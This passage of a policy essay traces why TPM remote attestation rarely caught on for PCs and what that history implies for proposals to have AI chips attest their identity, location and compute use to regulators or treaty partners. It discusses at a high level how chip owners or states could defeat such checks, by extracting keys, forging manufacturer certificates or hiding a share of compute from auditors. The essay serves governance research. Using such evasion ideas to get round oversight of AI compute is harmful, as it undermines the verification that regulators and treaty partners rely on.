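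- A formal analysis found that one compromised endorsement key could undermine enrolment for all TPMs. Casey and colleagues proposed a fix.

A determined company could presumably have coped with all this, but website operators had little reason to try. Loutfi and Jøsang wrote in 2016 that DAA had not caught on, and that neither DAA nor Privacy CAs were ever really implemented for TPM 1.2.

Variants of DAA had somewhat more success for a while. Intel used one with improved revocation, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), to attest SGX enclaves. In 2025 it shut down the EPID attestation service for SGX in favour of a system that uses conventional signatures and certificates. The FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for logging in without passwords, considered another variant, ECDAA, for proving that a login device was genuine. The web standard for such logins included ECDAA at first but dropped it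 in the 2021 version.

DAA also didn't help with the missing endorsement certificates, because the issuer, like a Privacy CA, needs a TPM's certificate before it can enrol that TPM.

### Was this what stopped attestation?

The identity system is a good explanation for why remote attestation was rarely used on the public's computers. In 2010 a website would have had trouble verifying quotes from strangers' PCs, because most TPMs had no certificate and nobody was running a service to vouch for them anonymously.

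Privacy fears and the identity system poorly explain why attestation was rare on company laptops, since an employer that registers its own machines' keys needs neither a Privacy CA nor DAA. Balfe and colleagues expected most of the certificate problems to disappear inside a single company. Garrett reported in 2016 that attestation was mostly confined to internal deployments, such as some companies' VPN logins and the server clusters his own employer was working on. That fits the identity explanation, but attestation was uncommon inside companies too, which must have another cause.

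The missing certificates also became less of an obstacle, because newer TPMs came with a certificate traceable to the manufacturer, as Garrett noted in the same post. A website that didn't care about its visitors' privacy could then have skipped the anonymity system and asked for the endorsement certificate directly. It would still have faced the relay problem and the lack of reference values.

There is even less evidence that public hostility stopped attestation. Stallman had reason to credit the protest, but in a 2015 postscript he wrote that the TPM had failed as a platform for enforcing copy restrictions "for practical reasons", and he no longer considered it dangerous. Garrett thought the early fears were justified, but he also attributed the outcome to practical obstacles.

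There is good evidence that the protest worked earlier, by shaping the design. The Article 29 Working Party met the TCG several times in 2003 and reported that the consortium had adopted several of its suggestions in TPM 1.2. The working party welcomed DAA as an improvement, but noted that it was optional and that applications would choose whether to use it. The opt-in rule probably mattered more in practice, because it contributed to vendors shipping TPMs switched off. The privacy dispute may therefore have caused some of the weak demand. But attestation remained uncommon even after vendors began shipping TPMs switched on.

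The protest did much less to limit verifiers' control over what software people run. A Privacy CA or DAA hides *which* computer is attesting, but the verifier still learns what software the computer runs and can still reject it. If hostility to this kind of control were enough to stop attestation, it should have stopped attestation on phones as well.

Privacy fears did not stop remote attestation on Android phones. Apps can use Google's Play Integrity service, formerly SafetyNet, to check whether a phone runs an approved version of Android. In a 2022 postscript, Stallman reported that some banking apps would no longer run on GrapheneOS, a modified version of Android. Schoen had feared that banks would do something very similar with browsers. Stallman concluded that the threat he had described in 2002 was now real. He also wrote that TPM 2.0 "really does support remote attestation", but his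 example of its use was Google's service, which does not depend on PC TPMs.

Play Integrity avoids most of the problems in this history. Google decides which versions of Android count as genuine and gives the app a verdict, so a bank needs no reference values, Privacy CA or DAA issuer of its own. The comparison is imperfect because phone owners were already used to more restrictions than PC owners were, but it suggests that the objections could not stop attestation once one company supplied the whole system and app developers wanted it.

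Online games are a closer test, because they involve TPMs in ordinary people's PCs. In 2003 Schoen listed preventing cheating among attestation's real benefits. In 2025 Activision required a TPM and Secure Boot to play *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7* on a PC, and said it would verify them by remote attestation. Players can refuse only by not playing, which is roughly what the critics meant by coercion. Anonymity is also of little use to a game publisher, which already knows its players by their accounts and wants to recognise computers previously used to cheat.

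## What the history implies for attestation by AI chips

Several proposals would have governments require attestation, much as Activision does, but from AI chips, the specialised processors that data centres use to train and run AI models. Aarne and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, made an early case for such features in 2024. Proponents hope a chip could prove to an export-control agency, a regulator or a treaty partner that its owner is following the rules.

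Whether the TPM's history counts against these proposals depends on what the chip attests to, who the adversary is, who has to publish the reference values, and who runs the verifier.

### What the chips would attest to

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, drew on a workshop of hardware security, machine learning and policy researchers. They described four mechanisms:

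- Chips could report facts about a training run, such as how much computation or which data it used.
- They could report how many chips a fast network links together, since training the most capable models takes large clusters.
- They could prove roughly where they are, which would help to catch smugglers.
- They could refuse to work without a valid licence.

All four are much more convincing if a chip can first prove its identity and which firmware it is running, and some chips already can. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Nvidia fuses keys into each H100, a widely used AI chip, during manufacture. The H100 checks the signature on its firmware when it starts and can produce an attestation report.

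Nvidia built these features for confidential computing, because cloud customers want proof that the company renting them a machine can't read their data. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains how an auditor could reuse the features. An AI company runs its model in a confidential virtual machine, which is a trusted execution environment (TEE) large enough for a whole operating system. The virtual machine encrypts its connection to the AI chip, requests the chip's attestation, and adds it to its own attestation. The auditor then requests the combined attestation, as a customer would. The attestation could show, for example, that the software logs how much computation each job uses and passes every prompt through a safety filter, without the auditor having to read any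 prompts.

A frontier model needs many chips at once. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that TEEs on AI chips did not yet support work spread across several chips, which would rule out attesting a frontier training run. That claim may be out of date, because Ansari took it from a 2024 proposal by Petrie and colleagues. They added that Nvidia had suggested its next generation of chips would support such work, and Nvidia has since released that generation. But even full support within one server would be far from enough to attest a training run across thousands of chips.

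### Why AI chips could be easier than PCs

AI chips avoid nearly all of the identity problem that TPMs had. Many early TPMs had no endorsement certificate, but a handful of companies design almost all advanced AI chips and can certify every key at the factory. A regulator also wants to know which chip produced an attestation, so nobody needs a Privacy CA or Direct Anonymous Attestation. Identifying each chip also makes stolen keys easier to deal with, because a regulator that keeps a register of chips can notice when one key turns up in two places and revoke it.

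Chip owners still have secrets to protect, such as their models' designs and training data. O'Gara and colleagues list leaks of intellectual property among the open problems. But protecting these secrets requires limiting what the verifier learns about the owner's work, which is a different problem from hiding which computer is attesting.

Data centres also resemble the managed servers on which TPM attestation has worked, and their operators buy the same model of chip in bulk.

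Demand for attestation is probably the biggest difference between AI chips and TPMs. Governments could require attestation, and some companies want it anyway. Gloria Z points to Apple, Google, WhatsApp and the start-up Tinfoil, which have published designs for AI services that use TEEs to prove that the provider can't see users' data. These companies have a commercial reason to fix many of the problems that an auditor would face.

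A requirement alone is not enough. US military units, for example, could comply with theirs just by buying TPMs. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) says that a verifier has no effect on security unless it grants or withholds something according to the result. A company's VPN server can withhold network access, and a regulator would need something similar to withhold, such as permission to buy more chips.

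Enforcement makes mistakes more harmful, however. When attestation wrongly fails on a laptop, one employee can't log in. The Trusted Computing Group warns that large AI machines have almost no slack, so widespread failures could leave an entire cluster idle. It also warns that a single false alarm could cause hardware worth millions to be declared unfit for use. Operators would have good reason to resist a strict verifier until false alarms were very rare.

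### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Location verification is the closest of these proposals to becoming law. In the usual method, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets its answer in 4 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server and can't be in mainland China. A slow answer shows much less, because ordinary network delays could explain it.

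This method avoids most of the TPM's difficulties. The verifier needs reference values only for the chip maker's firmware. Forwarding the request to another machine, which can defeat TPM attestation, doesn't help a smuggler whose chip is in Shanghai, because the round trip from Singapore would take at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler who copied the key out of the chip could still cheat by using the key to answer from another computer in Singapore.

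Estimates of the cost and value of location checks have become more cautious. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the think tank IAPS, found that software-only checks seemed feasible and relatively cheap. According to Ansari, IAPS expected to need several dozen servers and spend less than $1 million over several years. In September 2026, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) called the cost "feasible but non-trivial". CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* concluded that timing checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but had significant shortcomings that had received too little attention.

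The alternatives to timing checks looked worse. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only timing checks and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. His team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks did.

Even a perfect location check can't show who is using a chip or for what. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be running cloud services for a US company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China.

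The US Congress is still close to acting. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, aims to stop smugglers from diverting advanced AI chips to China. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

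On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congress had not yet released the final text or passed the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

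The Chip Security Act might not lead to much attestation. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a version that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, but periodic on-site audits count as such a mechanism. *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), published by the House Rules Committee, also allowed a US-headquartered company to certify that it still had its chips. If the final law keeps these options and the department accepts them, exporters could comply without timing any signals. That outcome would be much like the military's experience with TPMs.

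Nvidia has meanwhile started to require monitoring itself. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Faisal reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neocloud" customers (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. It can track processors for US government audits. The timing suggests the threat of legislation had some effect, though Nvidia may also have had other reasons. Monitoring may spread mainly because the supplier requires it, as with Google's Play Integrity on phones.

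### Firmware is much easier to attest than training code

A treaty or licensing system would probably need information about what the chips are doing as well as where they are. This raises the problem of reference values again.

Suppose a regulator oversees 10,000 chips of one model, for which the manufacturer has released three acceptable versions of the firmware. The regulator would compare all 10,000 quotes with the same three values, which the manufacturer can supply.

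Suppose an AI company uses these chips for a 90-day training run, and its engineers change the training code four times a day. Storing hashes of the resulting 360 versions is easy, but someone has to decide whether each version complies with the rules. If one reviewer needs two days per version, the run requires 720 person-days of review, or eight people working every day of the run. The company would also have to wait two days after each change or run code that nobody had approved.

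The easiest shortcut with TPMs was to accept anything a trusted vendor had signed. A regulator that trusts the chip maker can do the same for firmware, but not for training code, because the AI company that writes the code is the one the regulator wants to check.

The Trusted Computing Group acknowledges that a software hash is meaningful only when it is linked to real evidence about the software, such as an audit. It suggests that many customers could share one audit, or that operators could publish their software for anyone to inspect. Neither option suits AI training code well, because a single company uses the code, changes it constantly, and regards it as a trade secret.

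The rest of the data centre adds to the work, because the chips sit in servers with their own firmware and operating systems, and most server makers still don't publish reference values. Settings also matter, because an operator who can change an unmeasured setting may be able to change what the software does without changing its hash. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system by the security firm Trail of Bits, which identified incomplete measurements as a source of vulnerabilities. Measurements taken at launch can also miss later changes, for instance if an attacker takes over the operating system while it is running.

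One way to avoid these problems is to attest a small program or device that monitors the training code. Ansari describes a design by Petrie and colleagues in which a separate "guarantee processor" sits in a tamper-proof enclosure between the AI chip and the outside world and counts the chip's operations. The training code could then change every hour without affecting the reference values. Huh and colleagues had a similar idea for banks that check their customers' PCs. But a count shows only how much computation a company used, and is little evidence of whether it followed other rules.

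According to Ansari, nobody has built a working prototype of such a counter for governance. The H100 has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and they are accessible through firmware interfaces. The CNAS researchers estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to fully develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

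Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware, using published work rather than new tests. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. A "near-term" rating means that a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research.

| What the chip attests to | What the verifier needs | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and firmware | The chip maker's certificates and a short list of firmware values | Near-term if built on existing commercial TEEs, but needs research to resist states with physical access |
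| Location | The same, plus trusted servers nearby | Near-term in software, but needs research for strong tamper resistance |
| Amount of computation | The same, plus a counter that the owner can't falsify | Needs research |
| Properties of a training run | A judgement on each version of the code, or a trusted device that checks the run | Needs research |

### When the owner is the adversary

An employer that attests its own laptops wants the check to work, but a government checking AI chips may be dealing with an owner who wants to defeat the check and keeps the chips in a locked building.

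Manufacturers designed TPMs and TEEs mainly to resist software attacks. Researchers have broken TPMs by physical means and, more recently, extracted keys from TEEs. Guards and cameras reduce the risk of physical attack in an ordinary data centre, but not when the guards work for the adversary. Gloria Z considers physical key extraction relatively easy for a state trying to cheat on a treaty.

Ansari is somewhat more hopeful, and separates adversaries by their resources. Companies trying to save money would mostly attack the software, and existing protections can deal with much of that. A state could take individual chips apart in a laboratory, but doing this to thousands would be implausibly expensive. Ansari therefore thinks the hardware needs to make cheating costly and leave evidence for inspectors to find, much as nuclear safeguards do. This approach seems reasonable for a rule that only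 a large cluster could meaningfully break. It depends on inspectors getting to examine the chips, and on attackers not finding a cheap method that works on every chip of the same model.

A state might also fake attestations without using real chips, because anyone who controls the key that a manufacturer uses to certify its chips can produce valid attestations for chips that don't exist. Gloria Z thinks treaty partners would probably not accept a system that relied only on manufacturers based in one country. China would have little reason to trust certificates from Nvidia if it thought the US government could compel the company to issue false ones, and the United States would presumably have the same concern about Huawei and the Chinese government.

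Treaty verification also has to deal with chips that never attest, which are the most worrying ones. This problem hardly arose with TPMs, because a company that requires attestation before letting laptops onto its network can ignore the laptops that never connect. Even with a known chip, an operator could hide some of its use by starting a second virtual machine alongside the one it shows the auditor.

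Gloria Z gives a rough calculation. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second, and the operator hides 1 percent of their capacity. The hidden part performs

0.01 × 10,000 × 10^15 = 10^17 operations per second.

Hardware performing 10^17 operations per second would take about 116 days to reach 10^24 operations, a strict threshold in a treaty that MIRI researchers have proposed. Attestation would therefore need support from other evidence, such as electricity use, network traffic and surprise inspections. Gloria Z lists accounting for all computation among the problems without a settled solution.

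### Who publishes the values and who checks them

A government could require companies to publish reference values before selling or exporting AI chips. This rule would be fairly easy to enforce against a few chip designers, but harder to enforce against all the companies that make servers and network equipment. It also couldn't produce reference values for a customer's training code.

The separation between chip maker and operator is also weakening. The Trusted Computing Group notes that cloud providers increasingly make their own chips. Such a provider would certify its own keys and publish reference values for its own firmware. That might satisfy a customer who already trusts the provider, but a regulator would need an independent check on the provider's factory and code.

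The choice of verifier raises similar conflicts of interest. Nvidia supplies the monitoring software for Fleet Intelligence and also profits from selling the chips. CSET recommends that a third party certified by the Commerce Department run the servers for location checks. This could work for US export controls because one government makes the rules and can punish a dishonest verifier.

Under a treaty, each side would want to verify the other's chips without giving the other side power over its own. This matters most for licensing, because whoever issues the licences could shut down a rival's data centres. Petrie and colleagues propose that licences require approval from all or most of a group of governments. Ansari rates this shared control as speculative. Nobody has built a prototype, and it is unclear who would choose the governments or what would happen if one stopped responding.
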